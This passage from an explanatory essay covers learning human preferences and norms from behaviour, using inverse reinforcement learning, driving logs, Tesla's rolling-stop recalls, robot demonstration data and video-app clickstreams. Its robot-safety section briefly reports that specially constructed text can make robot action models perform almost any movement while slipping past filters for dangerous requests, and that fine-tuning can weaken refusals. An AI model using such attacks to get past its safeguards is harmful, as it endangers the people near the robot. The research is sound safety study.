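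Neither model tolerates an error in the discount rate, which determines how much less a reward is worth for each step of delay. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error here would lead to a similar reward function, and left the question for later. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that if the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be close to the true one. In the worst case the two functions are nearly orthogonal, which means that they have little to do with each other.

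Suppose a woman can pay 1,000 units today for something worth 1,005 to her tomorrow. She discounts by 1% a day, so tomorrow's benefit is worth 994.95 today. The offer is therefore worth about −5 to her, and she is reluctant to accept it. A learner that assumes she discounts by 2% would explain the same reluctance by estimating the benefit at about 1,015. A system that later combines that estimate with the correct discount rate will value the offer at about +5 and accept it on her behalf. The estimate is only 1% too high, but it reverses the decision because the cost and the benefit nearly cancel. With larger amounts, a much smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect.

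This is a serious difficulty, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem for errors about how the environment responds to actions, such as how quickly a car stops on a wet road. Both theorems concern the worst case, so the learner has no guarantee, but a typical estimate may not be badly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour produced large errors but better models reduced them.

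Knowing something about the reward in advance can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a condition under which the data determine the reward function exactly, if the model of choice is right. The researcher must know of some way of behaving that has an average reward of zero in every state. For example, a researcher might assume that buying nothing meets this condition, but the purchase records could not confirm it.

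### Choosing what one does not prefer

Economists call inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference", a term associated with Paul Samuelson. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the practice in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and several later works. He argued that people often choose something for reasons other than wanting it, such as thinking they ought to choose it.

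In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen imagines a dinner guest looking at a fruit basket with one apple left. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. A learner that gives fixed rewards to "apple" and "nothing" cannot explain both choices, because the first implies that she prefers nothing and the second that she prefers an apple. If it were trained only on her choices from baskets with one apple, it would conclude that she doesn't like apples, and an assistant relying on this might stop buying them.

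A defender of revealed preference can reply that the learner described the options badly. The guest was choosing between the last apple and nothing, and on balance she preferred to take nothing. A single reward function fits both choices when the options are described this way. But the learner must already know something about manners to know that being last matters and being green or on the left does not. The broader description also combines her liking for apples with her wish not to be rude, and an assistant doing her shopping needs to know about each separately. Sen thought economists had exaggerated how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn it from their choices.

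### Which rule people are following

Norms are also hard to infer from behaviour because any finite record of it fits many rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following. Kripke invents an operation called "quus", which gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57, so that all their past calculations fit both operations. For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what in the person's past makes 125 the correct answer rather than 5.

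A driving log has a more ordinary version of the same problem. If no pedestrian in it was carrying a double bass, the log fits both "give way to pedestrians" and "give way to pedestrians unless they are carrying a double bass". Simplicity helps more here than it did in separating wants from planning, because the exception makes the rule longer. A single recorded encounter with such a pedestrian could also settle the question. But simplicity helps little in choosing between "give way to people on foot" and "give way to people waiting at the kerb". If the log contains no wheelchair users, a system could learn either rule, and if it learned the first, it might not give way to a wheelchair user.

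People also break rules they accept. Kripke observes that people tend to make mistakes, so a description of what someone does cannot by itself define what would be correct. If most cars on a street with a limit of 30 travel at 34, the recorded speeds are consistent with a norm of staying under 30 that people often break, a norm of staying under about 35, or no norm at all.

Learning why people don't do something is harder still. Suppose that in a million recorded decisions, no driver mounts the pavement to get past a queue, and no driver goes round a roundabout forty times. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a learner could infer that each of these was either impossible or at least about 13 units worse than what drivers usually did. Both counts are zero, but drivers avoid the two actions for different reasons. They avoid the pavement partly because they think they ought to, and others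 would be outraged if they didn't. They avoid the forty laps because there is no point.

In Kripke's answer to the sceptic, we say that someone is following a rule when a community can check what they do and agree with or correct them. Corrections are also behaviour, and they can leave a record. Neighbours don't usually complain when someone skips a habit such as brushing their teeth, so if skipping an action regularly provokes punishment or complaint, that is evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense and not just a habit.

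Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 drivers approaching a car that is waiting to pull out. Of the 900 who let it in, 1% are honked at, compared with 20% of the 100 who don't. The braking data alone show only that drivers usually let the car in, but the difference in honking suggests that other drivers expect them to. A learner still has to make the normative assumption that honking expresses disapproval. Most drivers would accept that assumption, but it could be wrong in a particular case, because drivers also honk to warn each other, and the driver behind may honk at somebody who has stopped to be polite.

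Penalties and apologies can both be evidence of a norm. Drivers pay both speeding fines and motorway tolls, so a list of payments may not show which were punishments and which were prices. But drivers don't apologise for using a toll road. When a driver cuts in, hears a horn and raises a hand in apology, both the driver and the person who honked have treated cutting in as a breach. This is much better evidence of a norm than the horn or the hand alone.

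Reactions to violations are scarce where people obey a norm most faithfully. If nobody drives on the pavement, nobody is fined for it, and the record contains no reaction. A reaction can also show that a norm exists without showing whether people like it. Bicchieri describes groups that keep up a rule most members privately dislike. A member of such a group might punish someone for breaking the rule and still wish it would disappear.

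## Driving logs and robot demonstrations

Companies that develop self-driving cars record the car's pedals and steering, and also its surroundings, using cameras and laser scanners. Software turns the camera and scanner output into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with a position and speed for each, and a detailed map shows where they are on the road. Ettinger and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo described one such collection, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in 2021. It has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with ten readings a second, and its maps mark lanes, crossings and stop signs. A single scene can show the choices of dozens of people, most of them outside the recording car.

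Several norms of the road leave traces in such a log, though each trace could have another cause.

| Norm | What the log shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | The gap to the car in front, divided by speed | Dense traffic leaves no room for a longer gap |
| Merging | Whether a driver drops back before another car moves over | The driver was slowing for a queue anyway |
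| Yielding | Who slows down when two paths cross | One driver had not seen the other |
| Speed | Speed compared with the limit and with other cars | A bend, a hill or a parked police car |

The log also allows a comparison between drivers' behaviour and official advice. Britain's Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on roads with fast traffic, which is 56 metres at 100 km/h. If most drivers in a log keep 35 metres at that speed, a system that imitates them will keep a gap of about 1.3 seconds, because the recorded distances do not include the recommendation.

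### Making room for another driver

A driver who lets another car merge gives up a little time so that someone else can save some. Psychologists describe people's willingness to make such trades by their social value orientation (SVO), an angle that sets how much weight they give to another person's reward compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it to predict how drivers would move. In their model, each driver maximises this quantity:

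utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other driver's reward

Here φ is the driver's SVO. At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally. At 90° the driver counts only the other person's reward. At −45° the driver is competitive and wants a larger reward than the other person.

Suppose a driver loses 1 unit of time by opening a gap and saves the merging driver 3. An egoistic driver values this at −1 and keeps the gap closed. A prosocial driver values it at 0.71 × (−1 + 3), or about 1.4, and drops back. A competitive driver values it at −2.8, because he loses time and the other driver gains it. The decision flips at a social value orientation angle of about 18°, so a perfectly rational driver who opens the gap reveals only that his angle is above that.

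Schwarting and colleagues first used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what drivers want for themselves. They then predicted a path for each of many possible angles, assuming that each driver chooses the best response to the other. They gave the most weight to the angle whose predicted path was closest to the real one, and updated the estimate as the cars moved. They tested the method on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101.

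| Model of the drivers | Error in predicted position, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes | 1.00 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| Each driver has the single SVO that fits the whole merge best | 0.821 |
| The model re-estimates each driver's SVO during the merge | 0.753 |

Letting egoistic drivers respond to each other reduced the error by only 5%, so most of the 25% improvement came from SVO. But a better prediction doesn't establish a motive. In one merge, the driver already in the lane looked egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds as he dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. A person's general attitude to others probably doesn't change twice in a few seconds. He may have been following a norm of letting one car in and then closing the gap, and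 an adjustable SVO angle would fit that behaviour too.

Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of, a statistically significant difference. But merging drivers are running out of road, and the same person may push in at one junction and make room at the next, so the estimated angle probably reflects a driver's position as well as character. In a simulation where Schwarting and colleagues had set a driver's SVO to 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars strongly affected each other, because before and after that almost any angle would have produced the same driving.

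An estimate of other people's courtesy does not determine how courteous a self-driving car should be. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car might have a prosocial setting, or become more competitive when it needs to merge. In *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), engineers restricted the angle to between 0° and 90° because they wanted the car to yield to pedestrians when necessary. Engineers also chose this range for *RACE-SM* (2024), where it is part of the reward function of a car that learns to join a motorway by trial and error.

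Courtesy also depends on what other drivers expect. Schwarting and colleagues cite an analysis of self-driving car crashes in California. In 57% of them, a human driver rear-ended the self-driving car, often because it did something the driver had not expected. A full stop at an empty junction could be one such surprise.

### Rolling through stop signs

American traffic law requires a complete stop at a stop sign. Many drivers instead make a rolling stop, slowing to walking pace, looking both ways and carrying on. Tesla has had to deal with this habit in two systems, one in which engineers specified the behaviour by hand and another in which a neural network learned to drive from video.

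The hand-written version arrived in October 2020, in a test release of Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing by Tesla to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

1. The driver has enabled the function.
2. The car is approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
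3. It is travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detects no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility is good enough.
7. Every road into the junction has a limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The list resembles the informal rule, which many drivers seem to follow, that rolling through is acceptable when nobody is there to be hurt or delayed. Tesla's engineers had written this rule down, so no learning system had to infer it.

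The regulator was concerned with the legal rule and the risk of a collision. After meeting with it twice in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and the official notice again mentioned incomplete stops (Fortune, 2023). Both recalls came before Tesla demonstrated its video-trained system.

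Musk showed that system, version 12, on a live-streamed drive in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's claim that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. The previous version had more than 300,000 lines of explicit instructions, whereas this one learned by imitating drivers in videos from Tesla cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stopped at stop signs. The figure is the company's own, and it must depend on how slow a car has to be to count as stopped.

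If the estimate is roughly right, a system that copied drivers faithfully would make a full stop at about one in 200 junctions. For full stops to make up 99% of the training weight, Tesla would have to weight each one about 20,000 times as heavily as a rolling stop, or discard nearly all the rolling stops. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. But during the demonstration, the car slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted line.

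In 2022 Tesla could switch off a permission that its engineers had written. The 2023 system had picked up the behaviour from examples, so Tesla had to change what the network learned. The demand for that change came from outside the driving data, because the video could show that people roll through stop signs but not that the law forbids it or that a regulator would object.

Collecting more unselected video of stop signs would not have helped, because it would only have given the network more rolling stops to copy. On the same drive, the car also began to go through a red light when the left-turn signal went green. Musk's solution, quoted in Vice, was to give the network "a bunch more video of traffic lights". That makes sense for red lights, because most drivers obey them.

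### When copying good drivers is not enough

Imitation can also fail when the drivers in the data drive correctly. In 2018 Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo described ChauffeurNet, a network that learned from 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a simplified view from above, with the lanes, traffic lights and other road users already marked, and it predicted where the driver would go next. When trained only to copy the drivers, the network still could not handle complicated situations.

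One reason is drift. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake in 1 decision out of 10,000, and a trip takes 1,000 decisions. If it recovers immediately each time, it will make an average of 0.1 wrong decisions per trip. But a mistake may leave the car slightly too far to the left, where no expert in the data has ever been. If the imitator never recovers after its first mistake, the average rises to about 48 wrong decisions per trip. The imitator could predict an expert's next move very well and still drive badly when its own moves determine what it sees next.

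Expert logs contain few examples of recovering from a mistake and almost none of a crash, so Bansal and colleagues created some. They shifted the recorded car away from its real path and drew a smooth path back, so that the network could learn to correct itself. Some of these invented paths hit other cars or left the road, so the researchers also added penalties for both.

The network also had to distinguish causes from things that usually accompany them. A car about to stop at a stop sign has normally been slowing for several seconds, so a network given the car's recent movement can predict the stop without using the sign. This works on expert data, where a human has already begun to brake, but fails when the network has to start braking itself. The researchers hid the recent movement in half the training examples, which forced the network to use other clues. They then tested it in 20 simulated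 scenes, with and without the stop signs drawn in. The final version behaved correctly in all of them, which suggests that it was responding to the signs.

A driver can also have good reason to treat other cars as clues. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review of research on how drivers interact, gives the example of a driver who sees neighbouring cars stop and suspects that a pedestrian is crossing out of view. A network that learned to stop whenever its neighbours stop would do the right thing here, but might also stop beside a delivery van that had pulled over to unload.

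### How newer systems learn and take tests

Many newer driving systems still learn largely from people, but their developers choose the examples more carefully. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data supporting an application for European approval, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and presents obedience to traffic rules as one of the results. Trained operators drove nearly 2 million miles in Europe by hand to provide what the company calls Golden Manual data. Tesla's choice of these drivers, like Yaak's choice of driving instructors, is already a judgement about good driving.

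Tesla tested the system in six European cities between June and November 2025, with a safety driver ready to take over. The company counted a test as failed if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

| Situation | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 100% |
| Bus stops | 18,749 | 99.96% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 99.66% |
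| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 97.51% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.94% |
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.85% |

Stop signs and bus lanes had the lowest pass rates of all 24 situations, perhaps because the system copies people who bend the rules there. That may not explain the third-lowest rate, 94% at motorway exits, because missing an exit is more likely to be a navigation error than a bad habit. The results are Tesla's own and also depend on when the safety drivers chose to intervene. The company classed none of the failures as safety-critical.

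Speeding is a clearer case of conflict between practice and law. Tesla asked for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. To support the request, it analysed moments when its cars in Europe had been speeding with other vehicles nearby, so the analysis doesn't cover speeding on empty roads. After it excluded low speeds, 680 cases remained, and in 98% of them the car was travelling no faster than the median of the traffic around it. This is good evidence that the car keeps pace with others, but whether keeping pace justifies breaking the limit is a question about norms. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has since approved FSD in the Netherlands as a driver-assistance system, with the driver still responsible.

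Owners can also influence how closely the system follows traffic rules. In October 2025 Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the "Hurry" profile, according to its release notes. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) describes videos posted within a day of the release in which cars exceeded the limit by more than 15 mph and rolled through stop signs. Shepardson's *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile. Selecting the profile expresses the owner's preference for faster driving, but other people on the road have no say in that choice.

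NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation that month. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents in which FSD may have broken traffic laws, mostly by entering junctions on red or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to have stopped properly before driving through the red light. Simple imitation does not easily explain this, since few people drive that way. The network may have reacted to something that usually accompanies a green light, such as other cars moving off, but the reports do not establish a cause.

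Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA was examining 62 complaints by December and later gave Tesla until 23 February to respond. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), another case began in October 2026 with a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency has yet to accept or reject the petition.

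Researchers outside Tesla face the same choice between human practice and written rules when they design tests. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving model a score of zero if it runs a red light or drives on the wrong side of the road, but ignores the violation if the human driver in the same scene committed it too. This avoids penalising a model for crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, though it would also excuse a model for copying a person's bad driving.

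Xu and colleagues at Waymo took another approach in 2025 with *WOD-E2E*, a collection of about 4,000 rare and difficult driving scenes. Human raters scored several possible paths through each scene, and a model does well if its path resembles one that the raters liked. The standard is therefore the raters' opinion of good driving, which may differ from what the recorded driver did. Their scores may capture courtesy better than a fixed formula, but they judge each scene afterwards, without the time pressure a driver may feel.

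*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained without human driving data. It learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving among copies of itself, yet it drove in a fairly human way and outperformed earlier systems on recorded traffic scenes. Part of what looks like courtesy may therefore just be a good way to avoid collisions and delays. Human preferences still influenced the model, because the researchers wrote the reward function and people had designed the roads.

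### Inside a robot demonstration

Robot arms often learn from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records what happens. DROID, a large public dataset that Khazatsky and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes and 350 hours of work. The operator moves a virtual-reality hand controller, and the arm follows. A typical episode lasts about 17 seconds and is recorded 15 times a second, which produces about 250 rows of data.

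| Part of an episode | Example | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Two views of a table and one from the robot's wrist | The light, the arm's movement and objects that people had arranged |
| Joint positions | Seven angles, from the base to the wrist | The operator's hand, within the limits of the arm |
| Gripper position | A number between 0 (open) and 1 (closed) | The operator |
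| Written instruction | "Put the marker in the mug" | People who described the episode afterwards |
| Success label | Success or failure | The operator's judgement at the end |

In the episode for this instruction, the joint angles would change for a few seconds as the arm moved towards the marker. The gripper value would then rise but stop below 1, because the marker was between the fingers. The arm would lift, move to the mug and pause, and the gripper value would drop back towards 0.

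An operator who uses a robot arm to put a marker in a mug is doing a job for a research team that wants examples of robots moving objects. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the operator wanted the marker in the mug. DROID's operators listed the tasks that were possible in each scene and a program picked one, so they had some influence over the goal, but they had more over how they did the task. An operator who dislikes breaking things may approach the mug slowly, and one who wants to finish sooner may drop the marker from a height. These differences contain information about preferences, but they also reflect skill, tiredness and the awkwardness of moving a robot arm with a controller.

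The data are much less informative about which tasks people would refuse. Suppose a team gives its operators 1,000 instructions, and 10 of them are dangerous, such as pouring bleach into a drinking glass. The operators refuse those 10 and carry out the rest. If the team keeps only completed tasks, it has 990 episodes of people following instructions. A team that assigned only harmless tasks would have the same kind of record, so nobody could tell from the saved episodes which instructions the operators would refuse.

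Real training pipelines apply such filters. DROID keeps both failed and successful episodes, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence publishes training code that excludes episodes labelled as failures. This makes sense for teaching a robot to pick things up. But if an operator stopped halfway because a child reached across the table, the episode could be labelled a failure, and the robot might never learn from that decision. The code can also remove stretches in which the arm stands still, and some of those may be moments when a careful operator was hesitating.

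### Unsafe instructions

Some robots can nevertheless recognise a dangerous request. Many of the newest run on vision-language-action models, which are first trained on text and images and then learn from demonstrations to produce robot movements. A robot could learn from either stage that a request involving bleach is dangerous, but the text and images contain far more relevant material.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of judgement with the ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in their 2025 paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used AI models to turn hospital injury reports and images of real scenes into undesirable situations that a robot might face. A model then judged whether an action was acceptable, sometimes guided by a constitution, or written set of rules. Agreement with people's judgements was highest, at 84.3%, when the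 model used a constitution generated by a model from examples, and lower with human-written rules or no rules.

The benchmark tests judgements about text and images, so a model can do well without having seen any robot demonstrations. This is fairly strong evidence that demonstrations are not necessary for recognising danger. It is weaker evidence about what a robot will do, because a model that can identify a dangerous action in a question may still produce that action when it controls an arm. A 2025 follow-up by Jindal and colleagues, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The researchers also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. This training made the models respect such limits better, so general pretraining had not supplied everything they needed.

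Training a model to control a robot can also damage what it learned earlier. Zhou and colleagues, in *ChatVLA* (2025), found that robot training overwrote some of the links between images and words, and that further training on images and text helped restore them. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess and colleagues, 2025) reported that when a new component for producing movements was added and the whole system was trained together, less of the original model's knowledge carried over to the robot. Blocking the new component's corrections from reaching the language model helped preserve that knowledge. Hancock and colleagues (2025) described movements in ordinary words, so that robot data looked more like what the model already knew.

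These studies mostly measured general understanding and success at tasks, and a robot could keep both but become more willing to follow harmful instructions. This is a reasonable concern because Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training a chatbot on harmless examples of following instructions could weaken its refusals, even when nobody intended it. Robot demonstrations are also examples of people doing as they were asked. A direct test would give the same unsafe instructions to a model before and after robot training, and check both what the model wrote and whether the arm moved.

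Some developers use one model to reason about a task and another to turn instructions into movements, as Google DeepMind did in Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025). The first model can reject a request before the second receives it, but this protects people only if every instruction passes through the first model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker could use specially constructed text to make commonly used movement models produce almost any action. The text did not have to mention anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests might let it through.

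Later training can add other kinds of caution. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Zhang and colleagues penalised simulated robots for unsafe events and reduced the total penalty for violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method. As with ChauffeurNet, people had to specify which events were bad. In *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible* (2025), Hsieh and colleagues taught robots a simple form of refusal. They added examples that paired instructions mentioning an absent object with suitable replies, and the robots became much better at detecting such instructions. A laboratory could try the same with dangerous instructions by keeping the episodes in which an operator put the controller down and recording why.

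## Clickstreams

People who open a video app mostly choose for themselves what to do, unlike robot operators, who carry out tasks that a research team has set. A clickstream records what people do in the app. Each row describes one item the app showed one person, with the time and the person's reaction. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains about 322 million such rows from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They cover a month of viewing by 27,285 people and 12 kinds of reaction, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

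*Data Descriptions*, the guide to a similar dataset, includes an example row:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | 1 |
| Video | 1 |
| Time | 22 May 2023, 15:53:20 |
| Length of the video | 45.4 seconds |
| Playing time | 60.8 seconds |
| Click | 1 (yes) |

The video played for 15 seconds longer than its length, so it presumably started again. The viewer may have liked it enough to watch it twice, or may have put the phone down to answer the door. Another dataset's guide, also titled *Data Descriptions*, defines a "long view" as 18 seconds of playing time, or the whole video if it is shorter, so either case would count as one.

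Clickstreams look like ideal evidence of preference. They are plentiful; each person in Gao and colleagues' dataset left almost 12,000 rows in a month. Unlike driving logs, they can also include the choice set, because an app can record which thumbnails it displayed. In *KuaiVideo_x1*, "not click" means that a person previewed a video's thumbnail without clicking it. A learner could use these options directly in the Boltzmann formula, although the record would still omit some, such as closing the app.

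### From clicks to a ranking

A recommender uses past rows to predict what a person will do with new items. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes this process in notes on the code for its "For You" feed. The system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and finds others that resemble posts the user has reacted to. It removes posts the user has already seen and those from accounts they have blocked. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying, lingering on it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. A blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, puts the number of predictions at about sixty, so the company may have added more since May 2026.

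The weights can determine which post comes first. In 2023 Twitter published a set of them, and according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Suppose the network predicts that 10% of viewers will like a holiday photo, 2% will retweet it and 0.5% will reply. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.2. A post that starts a quarrel might get likes from 2%, retweets from 1% and replies from 3%, which gives it a score of about 0.8 and ranks it above the photo. The company can use the clickstream to estimate how often people will reply, but someone there had to decide how much a reply was worth.

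### What the interface decides

People tend to read a list from the top and stop before the end. *Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) sets out the usual assumption that a person clicks an item only if they notice it and find it relevant. If the probability that people notice each position is known, a learning algorithm can divide the clicks at that position by that probability. This correction gives more weight to clicks further down the list. Joachims and colleagues introduced it for rankings, as *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains.

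*Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) uses a simple formula for the probability of noticing an item:

P(noticed) = (1 ÷ rank)^η

The number η measures how steeply attention falls down a list. At η = 0 people notice every item, and at η = 1 they notice the fourth item a quarter of the time. Suppose an app displays the same list 1,000 times, and a cooking video in first place gets 100 clicks while a bicycle repair video in fourth place gets 40.

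| Assumed η | Chance of noticing fourth place | Corrected clicks, cooking | Corrected clicks, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| 1 | 25% | 100 | 160 |

The bicycle video overtakes the cooking video once η exceeds about 0.66, so the same 140 clicks can support either conclusion. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) derived weights from search-engine clicks and then adjusted them. The adjusted weights rise only from 1 in first place to 2.51 in tenth. The weight for fourth place is 1.58, which would give the bicycle video 63 weighted clicks, still fewer than the cooking video.

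A platform can measure how much position affects clicks by moving items up and down at random. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) lists other distortions, including people's trust in whatever comes first and an item's popularity. Corrections for position are less reliable far down a list. With η = 1, a single accidental click in hundredth place counts as 100 clicks.

Weighting clicks cannot correct for items that people never saw, because those items have no clicks to weight. Gao and colleagues' dataset contains about 32 million videos but covers at most one in 2,700 of the possible person-video pairs. Someone whose feed never includes opera leaves the same record whether they would have loved or hated it. A recommender that learns from this record is unlikely to show them opera, so their response to it may never be recorded.

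Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by experiment. For two weeks, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a recommended video with one chosen at random, without telling users. This produced about 1.2 million reactions, some 43 per person, to videos chosen independently of the recommender's predictions about what that person would like. But the random videos came from a pool of 7,583, so the experiment provides no such evidence about the millions of other videos.

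### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Even if an app showed everything and people noticed all of it, they might still click on things they would rather not watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating crisps at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and the host refills it, thinking the guest enjoyed the crisps, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

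Their model gives each user two selves. After every item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self is still interested after each item with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value of v from each item, but every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The model then gives two averages:

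Satisfaction = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

Session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items that follow once it has had enough, while the impulsive self keeps the session going. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. The platform then raises p to make its content more moreish.

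| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would last eight items and leave the user 0.5 worse off than if they had stayed away. The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app. The platform therefore sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits. Satisfaction is close to zero in the longest sessions, which come just before that point.

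Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform leaves p at 0 and finds more interesting content, raising q from 0.8 to 0.83, sessions again grow from five items to six, but satisfaction rises to 3. A platform that measures only session length cannot distinguish this improvement from the second row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to satisfy its users, so the mistake doesn't depend on greed or advertising. Moreish content isn't always harmful either, since a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, and up to a point the enjoyment can outweigh the wasted time.

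The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption is plausible for someone who keeps promising to delete an app, but more debatable for someone who believes they ought to watch lectures and is happy watching cat videos.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used Twitter's feed to compare what people did with what they said. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order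 and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The newest tweets are a useful comparison because they already reflect whom people chose to follow. If the algorithm's selection is angrier, that can't be only because users follow angry people. The table gives the differences between the two selections in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the newest tweets vary.

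| What participants rated | Algorithm's selection compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

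Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet the users who rated tweets for the study barely preferred the algorithm's choices overall, and they liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. This fits the idea that people have an impulsive self that reacts to angry posts and a reflective self that would rather see other posts, though most of the differences are modest. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and rating 20 tweets one by one is quite different from scrolling past them.

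Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of their 20 or so. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. However, most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. People also saw fewer tweets from their opponents. The algorithm had already picked about half of the available tweets, so a larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that people were willing to read. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

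### Hurried choices

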